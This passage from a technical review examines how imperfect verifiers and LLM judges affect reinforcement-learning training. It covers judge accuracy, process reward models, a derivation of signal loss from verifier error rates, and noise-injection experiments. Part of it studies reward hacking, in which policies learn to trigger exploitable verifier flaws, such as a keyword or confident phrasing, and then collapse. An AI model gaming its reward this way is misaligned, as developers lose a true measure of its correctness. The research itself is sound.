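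In the study's mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68 percent of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those by Qwen3-32B. Since J can't exceed the true-negative rate, it was at most 0.17 for the stronger solver. The comparison is fair in that it uses only problems on which every solver made at least one error. But Qwen3-32B comes from the same developer as the judge, so similarity between the two models could explain part of the drop. It can't explain all of it, because nearly all the judges, from several developers, had more trouble with stronger solvers in all three domains.

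Weak solvers contradict themselves, miscalculate or fail to give an answer, but Zhou and colleagues found fewer of these visible errors as solvers improved. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, training Tulu 3.1 on preferred responses also made its wrong answers harder to detect. Judges accepted some wrong GSM8K answers when they saw no explanation. When given explanations, judges caught 72 percent of these answers before this training and 60 percent after it.

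### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, so it could in principle reward good reasoning directly. Most of these models were trained on mathematics. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they transfer to MMLU-Pro. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 solutions to each question, and a plain vote chose the most common answer. A second vote weighted each solution by its lowest step score. The table gives the accuracy of the plain vote and the change in percentage points when two mathematics-trained models supplied the weights.

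| MMLU-Pro category | Plain vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Law | 35.93 | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | −0.13 | +0.34 |

Most categories had about 150 questions, so each question is worth roughly 0.7 points. The gains in history and philosophy amount to one question at most, and the largest gain in mathematics is only about seven questions.

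Zeng and colleagues then trained their own model, VersaPRM, on 84,098 solutions to other MMLU-Pro questions from all 14 disciplines. It outperformed the mathematics-trained models in every discipline. In law, it improved on the plain vote by 7.9 percent in their headline comparison, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM improved on it by 1.3 percent. Training on a mixture of subjects also worked better than training on the same amount of mathematics alone. A version built on a model specialized in mathematics did worse, which the researchers attribute to that model's limited general knowledge.

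VersaPRM's training labels came from Llama-3.1-70B, which was given the reference answers. People checked 30 solutions that the model had labeled error-free and agreed with 83 percent of its verdicts. When the researchers removed the reference answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from its prompt, agreement on these solutions fell to 7 percent, or two of the 30. The model was therefore poor at recognizing sound reasoning without this help, but the test doesn't show how much the reference answer alone contributed, because the researchers removed both at once.

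Even with better training, scoring steps may not be the best approach outside mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared models that score each step with models that score the whole solution. Among models that return a score without writing an assessment, step scoring was better in mathematics but had no advantage across the 14 disciplines of MMLU-Pro. Models that wrote an assessment and then gave one verdict on the whole solution were the most reliable overall, including on GPQA Diamond.

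Long solutions make reasoning harder to judge. If a process reward model correctly passes 97 percent of sound steps and its errors are independent, it will pass every step of a sound ten-step solution 74 percent of the time, but every step of a sound 30-step solution only 40 percent of the time. Noisy labels also make judging harder. People labeled the steps in mathematics, but a language model labeled them for MMLU-Pro, and Lee and colleagues found that flipping step labels at random badly hurt the models that only return a score.

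The comparison is somewhat unfair to step scoring because Lee and colleagues counted any solution with the right final answer as right. In the mathematics benchmark they examined, 15.3 percent of solutions contained a wrong step but ended with the right answer. Rejecting such a solution is an error if only the answer matters, but a developer who wants to reward valid reasoning may want it rejected.

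These models have weaknesses besides missing knowledge. *CoLD* (2025) corrected VersaPRM's step-length bias and improved accuracy in several MMLU-Pro categories, including biology, economics and philosophy. Mathematics can also be the harder subject to judge, since a model must be good enough at mathematics to recompute a step. In *MPBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions with images, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 4.3 points above chance at assessing reasoning steps in science, 7.7 above in common sense, and 0.7 below in mathematics.

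### A judge trained to penalize guessing

Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a knowledge verifier meant to avoid rewarding lucky guesses. Its developers collected about 120,000 questions in ten disciplines and kept those on which their base model gave inconsistent answers. They labeled new responses as right or wrong, and as certain or uncertain based on how consistently a model gave the same answer. They trained the verifier to prefer responses that were both right and certain over all others.

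On the knowledge questions of three benchmarks, the model had to give the better of two responses a higher score without seeing them side by side. The 72-billion-parameter version succeeded 68.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 52.5 percent for its base model and 64.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning. It still failed on almost a third of the pairs.

Consistency is also only a rough substitute for sound reasoning, since a model can reach the right answer by the same bad argument every time. The finished SafeWork-R1 model improved by an average of 13.45 percent on seven general benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. Shanghai AI Lab combined several verifiers and training stages, so this figure doesn't show how much the knowledge verifier contributed.

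### Stronger judges, other model families and search

Zhou and colleagues found that using a stronger judge, GPT-4o instead of Qwen2.5-7B, helped less on the hardest questions and with the strongest solvers. In natural language reasoning, both judges caught fewer than half of the strongest solver's errors, and GPT-4o caught fewer than Qwen2.5-7B.

However, the best models are now far ahead of GPT-4o and score close to the maximum on GPQA Diamond. In the simple model above, a judge that is right 95 percent of the time on four-option questions has a J of about 0.93. A current frontier model should therefore be an excellent judge of final answers when training a small policy on exam questions. But it could write the answer key just as well, and it does not help a developer whose policy is already as strong as any available judge. A high exam score also does not prove that a model can recognize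 a bad argument for a correct answer.

Using a judge from another model family has better support. Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models judged their own solutions, larger ones within a family, and the largest across families. Judges whose own solutions were more similar to the solver's accepted more wrong answers, even across families, which corresponds to a higher $c$ in the formula above. Training for reasoning made Qwen models worse at judging their own solutions and better at judging those of other families, so a policy is a particularly poor choice to supply its own rewards. But even when judge and solver came from different families, gains were smaller on knowledge benchmarks than on mathematics and puzzles, so using a different family reduces shared errors without supplying missing facts.

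Search tools could supply those facts, but the evidence for them is indirect. Zhu and colleagues' fact-checking results show that outside information helps, but that information came from a stronger model's memory, not a search engine. Lee and colleagues did not test tools but cite earlier work in which tools reduced errors in automatic labels. Search should help most when one source can settle a question, such as which drug reverses warfarin. It is less certain to help on GPQA, where skilled people with unrestricted web access scored only 34 percent, because a judge may find every relevant fact and still fail to identify which ones apply to the question.

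## How does overlap between the scores of right and wrong answers limit learning?

The more a verifier's scores for right answers overlap with its scores for wrong answers, the weaker the average training signal toward right answers, and the more samples training needs to distinguish that signal from random variation. If the verifier's errors are random, the policy still moves toward right answers as long as the verifier accepts them more often than wrong ones. But if the verifier rewards particular wrong answers every time, overlap can also cap the accuracy that training reaches.

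### From two distributions to J

Suppose a verifier gives every response a score, and training rewards the responses that score above a threshold. The true-positive rate $T$ is the share of right answers above the threshold, and the false-positive rate $F$ is the share of wrong answers above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Their difference, $J = T - F$, is largest when the threshold is set where the score distributions of right and wrong answers cross. If the two curves cross only once, this maximum is 1 minus the area that lies under both curves. If the distributions are identical, $J$ is zero at every threshold.

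In the simplest case, both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation, and their means lie $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad J_{\text{best}} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$.

| Separation $d$ | AUC | Best J | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
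|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 64% | 36% |

In Yu and colleagues' test, General-Verifier had these two AUCs on mathematics and on general questions. Its J was higher, at 0.84 and 0.38, because it only answers true or false.

The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots $T$ against $F$ as the threshold moves, so verifiers with the same AUC can have different values of J. For a yes-or-no verifier, the curve is a single point joined to the corners by straight lines. For normally distributed scores, the curve bows out above the lines that join its best threshold to the corners, and the extra area comes from the other thresholds. A reward based on one threshold can't use the information from the others.

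### Why the average advantage shrinks by J

Let $a$ be the share of the policy's answers that are right. The average reward is then

$$m = aT + (1-a)F$$

Subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of answer gives the expected mean-centered advantages:

$$\text{right: } T - m = (1-a)\,J \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } F - m = -a\,J$$

With a perfect verifier, $T$ is 1 and $F$ is 0, so the advantages are $1-a$ and $-a$. An imperfect verifier multiplies both by $J = T - F$, because subtracting the mean removes any reward that right and wrong answers receive equally often.

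When J is zero, the expected advantages are also zero. Individual responses still get rewards, so the policy still changes, but it drifts at random. When J is negative, the expected advantages change sign and training favors wrong answers. J can be negative with real judges. Zhou and colleagues' judges had a balanced accuracy below 0.5 on hard natural language reasoning questions, which means J was below zero.

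### A group of eight with a poor verifier

A verifier that accepts 80 percent of right answers and 42 percent of wrong ones has a J of 0.38, the same as General-Verifier on general questions. In a group of eight responses, two of them right, it rewards on average 1.6 right answers and 2.52 wrong ones, so about 61 percent of the rewarded answers are wrong.

The average update still favors right answers. The mean reward is 0.515, so a right answer has an expected advantage of 0.80 − 0.515 = +0.285 and a wrong one has 0.42 − 0.515 = −0.095. A perfect verifier would give +0.75 and −0.25, so noise reduces both advantages to 0.38 times their original size. Wrong answers receive most of the rewards only because there are three times as many of them, and each is less likely to be rewarded than a right answer.

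In a single group of answers, the wrong ones can get a higher average reward than the right ones. If the verifier's errors are independent, this happens in about 10 percent of such groups. Right answers get the higher average in about 80 percent, and the two tie in the remaining 10 percent. Training averages over many groups.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and as Gupta and Joshi point out, this adds a second factor to the scaling by J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the result for large groups. The gap between the expected advantages of right and wrong answers becomes

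$$\frac{J}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

For a perfect verifier the gap is $1/\sqrt{a(1-a)}$. The noisy verifier therefore keeps a fraction

$$c = J\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m(1-m)}}$$

of the clean signal. This fraction is also the correlation between the reward and the correctness of the answer. For the verifier above, $c$ is 0.33 when a quarter of the answers are right, somewhat less than its J of 0.38.

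Because of the division, the signal depends on the type of error as well as on J. For example, suppose two verifiers both have a J of 0.3. The first rejects 70 percent of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, while the second accepts every right answer and 70 percent of wrong ones. When the policy is right 10 percent of the time, the first verifier keeps 53 percent of the clean signal and the second keeps 20 percent. When the policy is right 90 percent of the time, the first keeps 20 percent and the second 53 percent. False positives therefore reduce the signal more on hard questions, and false negatives reduce it more on easy ones.

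In groups of eight, the difference at 10 percent accuracy is much smaller, about 33 percent versus 26 percent, because the first verifier leaves many groups without any reward. The order is still the same, and it agrees with Rad and colleagues' training runs on programming problems, which started at about 13 percent accuracy. In those runs, false negatives did less harm than false positives at equal J.

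### How many more samples a noisy verifier needs

Each update contains noise as well as signal because the rewards that push responses up or down depend partly on chance. Averaging over $N$ responses reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to $J\sqrt{N}/s$. If the reward variance stays the same, the number of responses needed to reach a given ratio grows as $1/J^2$.

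When J falls from 0.84 to 0.38, the number of samples needed grows by a factor of (0.84/0.38)², or about five. For the thresholded normal scores, J falls from 0.68 to 0.27, and the number of samples needed grows by a factor of about six.

This estimate is rough and probably pessimistic. Rad and colleagues follow only the average update, and in their analysis a J of 0.5 means roughly twice as many training steps. The number of steps therefore grows as $1/J$, and going from 0.84 to 0.38 takes only about 2.2 times as many. Their estimate is better if a run already averages over enough responses for random variation to matter little, while the factor of five applies if random variation limits progress.

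### Why hard questions suffer most

The table uses the same verifier, with a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.42, on questions of different difficulty. The third column, $1/c^2$, is the number of responses needed with this verifier divided by the number needed with a perfect verifier for the same signal-to-noise ratio.

| Policy's accuracy on the question | Rewarded answers that are wrong | Responses needed, relative to a perfect verifier | Groups of eight with no right answer |
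|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 7 times | 0.4% |
| 25% | 61% | 9 times | 10% |
| 10% | 83% | 19 times | 43% |
| 2% | 96% | 86 times | 85% |

The last column explains much of the increase. With a perfect verifier, a group without a right answer causes no update. This verifier accepts at least one of the eight wrong answers in such a group 99 percent of the time, so nearly all of these groups produce updates that contain only noise.

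Hard questions are slow to learn even without noise. In Rad and colleagues' model, a policy trained with a perfect verifier improves fastest when it is right half the time.

The table also assumes that the verifier is equally good on easy and hard questions, which is often false. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free verifier that rejected 49.0 percent of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined eight language-model judges on GPQA and found that both their true-positive and false-positive rates varied with difficulty.

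Ignoring this variation makes judges look more useful than they are. Iyengar measured how much the majority of nine judge calls improved on a single call when choosing among 64 candidate answers. Using one pair of error rates for all of GPQA gave a predicted gain of 10.0 percentage points, but the actual gain was 4.8.

### Does noise change only the speed?

Rad and colleagues conclude that it does, provided J is positive. They treat a question as a choice between a few recurring lines of reasoning, some right and some wrong. With one of each, accuracy changes at the rate

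$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,\big[a(1-a)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive between 0 and 1. Accuracy therefore climbs toward 100 percent if J is positive, stays put if J is zero, and falls toward zero if J is negative. With several right lines of reasoning, the one that starts out most common crowds out the others.

This mean-field analysis follows the average update, ignoring the randomness of finite groups, and assumes small steps. Under these conditions, the clipping in GRPO does not affect the leading term, but a penalty for drifting from the original policy does. With this penalty, accuracy settles at the level where the effects of the rewards and the penalty balance, and that level is lower when J is lower.

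The size of this effect is easier to calculate for a simpler objective, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy, a standard measure of drift. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies the original odds of a right answer by $e^{J/\beta}$. Starting from 25 percent accuracy with $\beta = 0.25$, a perfect verifier raises accuracy to 95 percent, and one with a J of 0.38 raises it to 60 percent. With $\beta = 0.05$, both end above 99 percent, so verifier noise barely lowers final accuracy when the penalty is weak.

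The more serious limit comes from the assumption that errors are random. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, studied a verifier that always gives the same response the same score. They proved that as the drift penalty goes to zero, the best policy for a thresholded reward becomes the original policy restricted to the responses the verifier accepts. Its accuracy is the verifier's precision:

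$$\frac{aT}{aT + (1-a)F}$$

For the verifier in the group of eight, this is 0.20/0.515, or 39 percent. The other analysis gives 100 percent for the same J, error rates and starting accuracy.

The effect of a 42 percent false-positive rate depends on whether the verifier's errors are random or fixed for each answer. If they are random, a wrong answer has a 42 percent chance of a reward each time the policy produces it, so a right answer with an 80 percent chance always has the higher expected reward. If they are fixed, 42 percent of wrong answers are rewarded every time, and the policy gets as much reward for them as for the right answers the verifier accepts.

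Real verifiers are closer to the second case. A rule-based verifier gives the same verdict on the same text, and language-model judges often make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one call raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent and of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, so J stayed at 0.42. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and the majority vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

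The figure of 39 percent describes the best policy for one question considered alone, so it still does not predict the result of a training run. A policy trained on thousands of questions mostly learns behaviors that carry over between them. A wrong answer that the verifier happens to accept on one question helps little on others, unless it passes because of a feature that the policy can reproduce elsewhere.

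### Using the score itself as the reward

A threshold of 0.5, for example, gives scores of 0.51 and 0.99 the same reward. If the score itself is the reward, the difference between the mean scores of right and wrong answers replaces J in the derivation above. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the correlation between score and correctness again determines how much of the signal remains.

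Replacing the full score with a threshold wastes the most samples when the scores of right and wrong answers overlap heavily. In the normal example with equal numbers of right and wrong answers and a separation of 2, the correlation with correctness is 0.71 for the full score and 0.68 for the best threshold. Thresholding therefore requires about 7 percent more samples. With a separation of 0.7, the correlations are 0.33 and 0.27, and thresholding requires about 46 percent more samples.

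*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes two properties that make a graded score useful. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the answers that score 0.7 are right. It is sharp if it is often close to 0 or 1. A verifier that gives every answer a score equal to the policy's overall accuracy is calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The paper studies when a cheap verifier can replace an expensive one, but the distinction also applies to training. For a calibrated score, the difference between the mean scores of right and wrong answers equals the variance of the score divided by $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the policy's overall accuracy, so a sharper score gives a stronger signal.

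GRPO does not need fully calibrated scores, because adding a constant to every score in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged.

This insensitivity to scale also creates a problem. Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong, seven score 0.30 and the eighth scores 0.32. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a perfect verifier would give the only right answer in a group. With a threshold of 0.5, all eight rewards would be zero and the policy would not change. Graded rewards therefore provide more information in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, but add noise in groups that contain only one kind. Algorithms that subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation mostly avoid this problem, because the advantage in this example would be about 0.02, which has little effect.

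### Why the top of the score range matters most

The AUC gives equal weight to every pair of right and wrong answers. That suits weak selection. If a system samples two answers and keeps the one with the higher score, Dorner and colleagues' formula for its accuracy implies a gain of

$$a(1-a)\,(2\cdot\text{AUC} - 1)$$

so nothing about the verifier matters except its AUC. With 25 percent accuracy and an AUC of 0.69, the gain is about 7 points.

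Stronger selection depends on a smaller part of the distributions. When a system samples many answers and keeps only the best, the middling scores no longer matter, and its accuracy depends on how many of the highest-scoring answers are right. Let $k$ be the slope of the ROC curve at its lower left corner, where the threshold is so strict that the verifier accepts almost nothing. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the curve starts at zero, accuracy approaches

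$$\frac{k\,a}{k\,a + (1-a)}$$

as the number of samples grows. The limit is the same whether the system keeps the best of a fixed number of answers or samples until one passes a very strict threshold.

Suppose 10 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones receive the maximum score. The slope there is 2, and a policy that starts at 25 percent accuracy cannot get beyond 40 percent, however well the verifier separates the remaining answers. The limit is less strict in the example with normally distributed scores, because nearly every answer with a high enough score is right. With a separation of 0.7, a threshold that admits 1 percent of wrong answers gives a precision of 63 percent, and one that admits 0.1 percent gives 74 percent. Real verifiers can't be expected to separate answers this well at the highest scores, since they can confidently give a wrong answer the maximum score.

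Training resembles this kind of selection. As high-scoring responses become more common, GRPO increasingly compares them with one another, and the policy improves only if right answers still score higher than wrong ones among them. Dorner and colleagues' theorem about the best policy supports this analogy, but it concerns the end point of an idealized objective, and their experiments tested resampling, not training.

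Tests with few samples do not reveal the limit. If a system samples until an answer passes a lenient threshold, its accuracy depends on the opposite end of the ROC curve from the one that determines the limit. If it keeps the better of two answers, its accuracy depends on the whole area under the curve. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for both methods, the same early results can lead to very different limits. On GSM8K, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy with few samples and differed only with more. A verifier that does well on typical responses before training may therefore stop being useful once the policy produces mostly high-scoring ones.

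### Measured score distributions

*UNISCALE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the score distributions for both right and wrong answers, from 105,840 responses to 210 questions. Right answers had a mean score of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.18, with most scores close to 1. Wrong answers had a mean of 0.60 and a larger standard deviation of 0.29. The AUC was 0.81. Two normal distributions with these means and standard deviations would give 0.80, so the normal model works reasonably well here even though the scores are not normally distributed.

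The correlation between score and correctness was 0.51. By the calculation above, training with this score as the reward would need about four times as many responses as training with a perfect verifier. The estimate is uncertain because most of the study's sampling methods had already used the verifier to select the answers in these distributions.

The scores of right and wrong answers can overlap far more on GPQA. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested existing reward models on answers by Llama-3.1-8B. Hard questions are those Llama answered correctly less than a fifth of the time. For the last two columns, Bae set a strict threshold meant to admit 1 percent of wrong answers and applied it to new questions. Weaver is a score that combines many judges and reward models.

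| Score on GPQA | AUC, all questions | AUC, hard questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2Reward7B | 0.60 | 0.51 | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| QwenPRM | 0.59 | 0.44 | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| ArmorRM | 0.57 | 0.52 | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| Weaver | 0.51 | 0.50 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

If the scores were normally distributed, an AUC of 0.60 would correspond to a best J of only about 0.14. InternLM2Reward7B and QwenPRM have almost the same AUC but differ at the top of the score range. If a quarter of all answers were right, 57 percent of the answers above the strict threshold would be right for InternLM2Reward7B and 70 percent for QwenPRM.

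These scores do not show that GPQA is harder to judge than mathematics, because five of the same reward models did no better overall on MATH-500, where their AUCs were between 0.43 and 0.64. But Iyengar found a large difference between the two benchmarks for Weaver when Llama-3.1-70B wrote the answers. Picking the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86 to 93 percent accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81 percent with the judges. On GPQA it gave about 43 percent, less than the 46 to 49 percent from a single judge call.

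The apparent conflict may arise partly because Bae pooled answers to different questions. A pooled AUC includes comparisons between answers to different questions, which GRPO never makes. Pooling can inflate the AUC of a verifier that gives easy questions higher scores, and it can lower the AUC of a useful verifier that gives them lower scores. On a benchmark of software repairs, Iyengar measured an AUC of 0.79 over all pairs but 0.75 within tasks. The AUC of 0.81 in *UNISCALE* also pools questions, so the AUC within questions, which is what matters for training, may be lower. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only responses to the same question.

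Overlap also depends on the format of the questions. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small network to predict whether an answer is right from the model's confidence in each token, without seeing the text. The scores of right and wrong answers separated visibly on GSM8K, MATH and the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU. On ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning with tempting wrong options, the scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and much better for a 7-billion-parameter one.

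### Shared errors and moving distributions

The derivation treats each verdict in a group as an independent draw, but a verifier's errors on responses to the same question tend to occur together. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures across eight responses to a question, though part of this may reflect the question's difficulty. At that correlation, eight verdicts give about as much information on the verifier's error rate as 1.7 independent ones.

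Errors shared across answers to the same question can change what the policy learns without changing the average J. A J of 0.38 could mean that the verifier is equally unreliable on every question, or that it judges answers to 38 percent of questions perfectly and rejects every answer to the rest, perhaps because their reference answers are phrases it cannot parse. In the second case, the policy learns at full speed from the 38 percent and learns nothing from the rest, and sampling more responses to the rest does not help.

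The score distributions of right and wrong answers also shift during training, because the policy's answers change. Zhou and colleagues found that judges catch fewer of a stronger solver's errors, so a verifier may get worse as the policy improves. Iyengar found a milder version of this effect with 19 reward models on MATH-500. For 16 of them, wrong answers by a 70-billion-parameter model passed a fixed threshold more often than those by an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each solver so that 90 percent of its right answers passed, this held for only 9 of the 19 reward models, which is what chance would produce.

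In that case, the scores of right and wrong answers had mostly risen together. Subtracting the group mean from a graded reward would cancel such a shift, while a fixed threshold would let more and more wrong answers through. Neither method helps if the scores of wrong answers rise faster than those of right ones, since J then shrinks and can eventually turn negative. Rad and colleagues' equation allows for error rates that change over time, but their experiments kept these rates fixed.

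## Which verifier errors slow training, and which ruin it?

Random verifier errors mostly slow training, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger can ruin it, even if they are rare at the start. Errors that recur on particular questions but don't teach the policy a trick that works everywhere tend to lower final accuracy without destroying it. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers can corrupt an accurate verifier on purpose and still measure the policy's true accuracy.

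### Three kinds of error

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues call a verifier error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. If the probability also depends on anything else about the question or the response, the error is systematic. Gupta and Joshi add that a systematic false positive is exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

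A verifier that flips each verdict with 10% probability makes random errors. A wrong entry in the answer key causes a systematic error that the policy mostly can't exploit, because it rewards only one wrong answer to one question. A judge that accepts any confident-sounding response makes an exploitable error, because the policy can learn to sound confident on every question.

Egashira and colleagues compared these errors on a single task, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers. They added errors to a program that could otherwise check the answers exactly. They then trained two base models for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested them on 500 new problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

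| Error built into the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random: accepts half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random: rejects half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
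| Accepts any response with a certain programming term | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. The initial error rate did not predict the outcome, since training could collapse completely even when the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at first. In such a run J starts close to 1, while it was only 0.5 in the two runs with random errors.

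### Random errors

Plesner and colleagues measured how much random error a policy tolerates in programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and evaluated it on 90 others using correct verdicts. In the main experiment, they inverted all the test results for an entire group of 16 responses with probability $p$, so J equals $1-2p$. The score is the average share of tests passed, minus a penalty for responses without a code block. It was 48.7 percent before training.

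| Groups inverted | J | Score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 89.0 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 88.4 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 88.4 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 87.0 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 80.6 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 35.5 |

Each figure averages three to six runs. At 20 percent noise, the 95 percent interval for the difference from clean training extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The penalty for missing code blocks had no noise, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting.

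Inverting a whole group is a mild form of noise. It flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so the policy gets either the correct update or its exact opposite. If groups are inverted with probability $p$, the average update is $1-2p$ times the clean one. Inverting single responses did more damage at the same J. With 10 percent noise, the best score was 86.4 percent for single responses and 89.1 percent for whole groups, compared with 90.0 percent for clean training, although the single-response figure comes from only two runs.

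Part of this difference may come from groups in which every response is correct, which become common late in training. Inverting every verdict in such a group leaves its rewards equal, so the group has no effect on the policy. If each of the 16 verdicts instead flips independently with a probability of 10 percent, at least one flips in 81 percent of these groups. When only one flips, that response gets an advantage of −3.9, so training strongly penalizes a correct answer. Real verifiers probably fall between these two cases, since their errors on one question are correlated but not identical.

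Plesner and colleagues ran the only test on GPQA with injected noise, using the 250 training questions described earlier. They trained Qwen3 8B with a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of tokens. The model's best score on Diamond rose from 54.0 percent before training to 60.0 with exact rewards, 60.4 with rewards inverted in 5 percent of groups, and 60.3 with 30 percent. Each setting had one run. The standard error was about 3.5 points, so the test could easily have missed a loss of half the six-point gain. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how much noise training on science questions can tolerate.

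Random errors do more harm when a policy starts out weak and training is short. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems for two passes through the data, starting from about 13 percent accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that the model reached 20.8 percent with clean rewards. With a J of 0.3, it reached 16.0 percent when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 percent when most were false positives. Those gains are roughly 40 and 20 percent of the gain with clean rewards. When J was negative, accuracy fell during training, as their theory predicts.

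In the first table, OLMo3-7B shows the reverse order. It lost more accuracy when the verifier rejected half of its right answers than when it accepted half of its wrong ones. This fits the earlier calculation that false negatives weaken the signal more when most answers are right, since OLMo3-7B ended above 90 percent accuracy with clean rewards. Qwen3-1.7B is an exception, because its final accuracy was also high but it lost slightly more from false positives.

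In mathematics, *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) flipped the rewards for whole questions. Gupta and Joshi report that with rewards flipped for 40 percent of questions, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.85 percent without noise. At 50 percent, where J is zero, the model learned nothing. Its starting score of below 5 percent suggests that much of the gain came from learning to present an answer properly.

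Noise did more damage in other runs. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the verdicts on 30 percent of questions, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its training. *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) found that independent random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi point out that those runs had a fixed length, a penalty for drifting from the original policy, and no clipping. Restoring the clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points. Random noise is therefore harmless only if the model and training setup are suitable and training runs for enough steps to make up for the slower learning.

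### Errors tied to particular questions

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied wrong answer keys. Earlier researchers had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as the key and reported results close to those with correct keys. Zhu and Kang removed the 16.4 percent of these supposedly wrong answers that were right and repeated the training on the remaining 12,769 mathematics problems.

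A policy trained with every answer key wrong scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys. On the AIME and AMC competition problems, it scored 10.0 and 8.5 points lower. It did no better than a policy rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. The average drop in score across five benchmarks grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10 percent to 9.8 points at 100 percent.

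These losses are smaller than expected from J. If every key is wrong, the verifier never rewards a right answer, so J is below zero whenever a wrong answer matches the key. Rad and colleagues' equation then predicts that accuracy falls to zero. However, the policy's single-attempt accuracy ended slightly above where it started, though it solved fewer problems than before when given several attempts. This is probably because the habit of putting answers in a box carries over to other problems, while a specific wrong answer rarely does.

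Still, the policy could exploit these errors on individual questions. It earned 149 percent more reward when the answer key was wrong than when it was correct, because the wrong keys were answers it already tended to give. But no single behavior earned the reward on every question with a wrong key.

Answer keys that the policy rarely matches can do even more damage. When Zhu and Kang used random integers as the key, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Most groups would contain no match and cause no update, but one accidental match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.9, and almost every such match is a wrong answer.

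Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. Because these errors were not synthetic, the result is some of the best evidence on how much flawed answer keys hurt training in practice.

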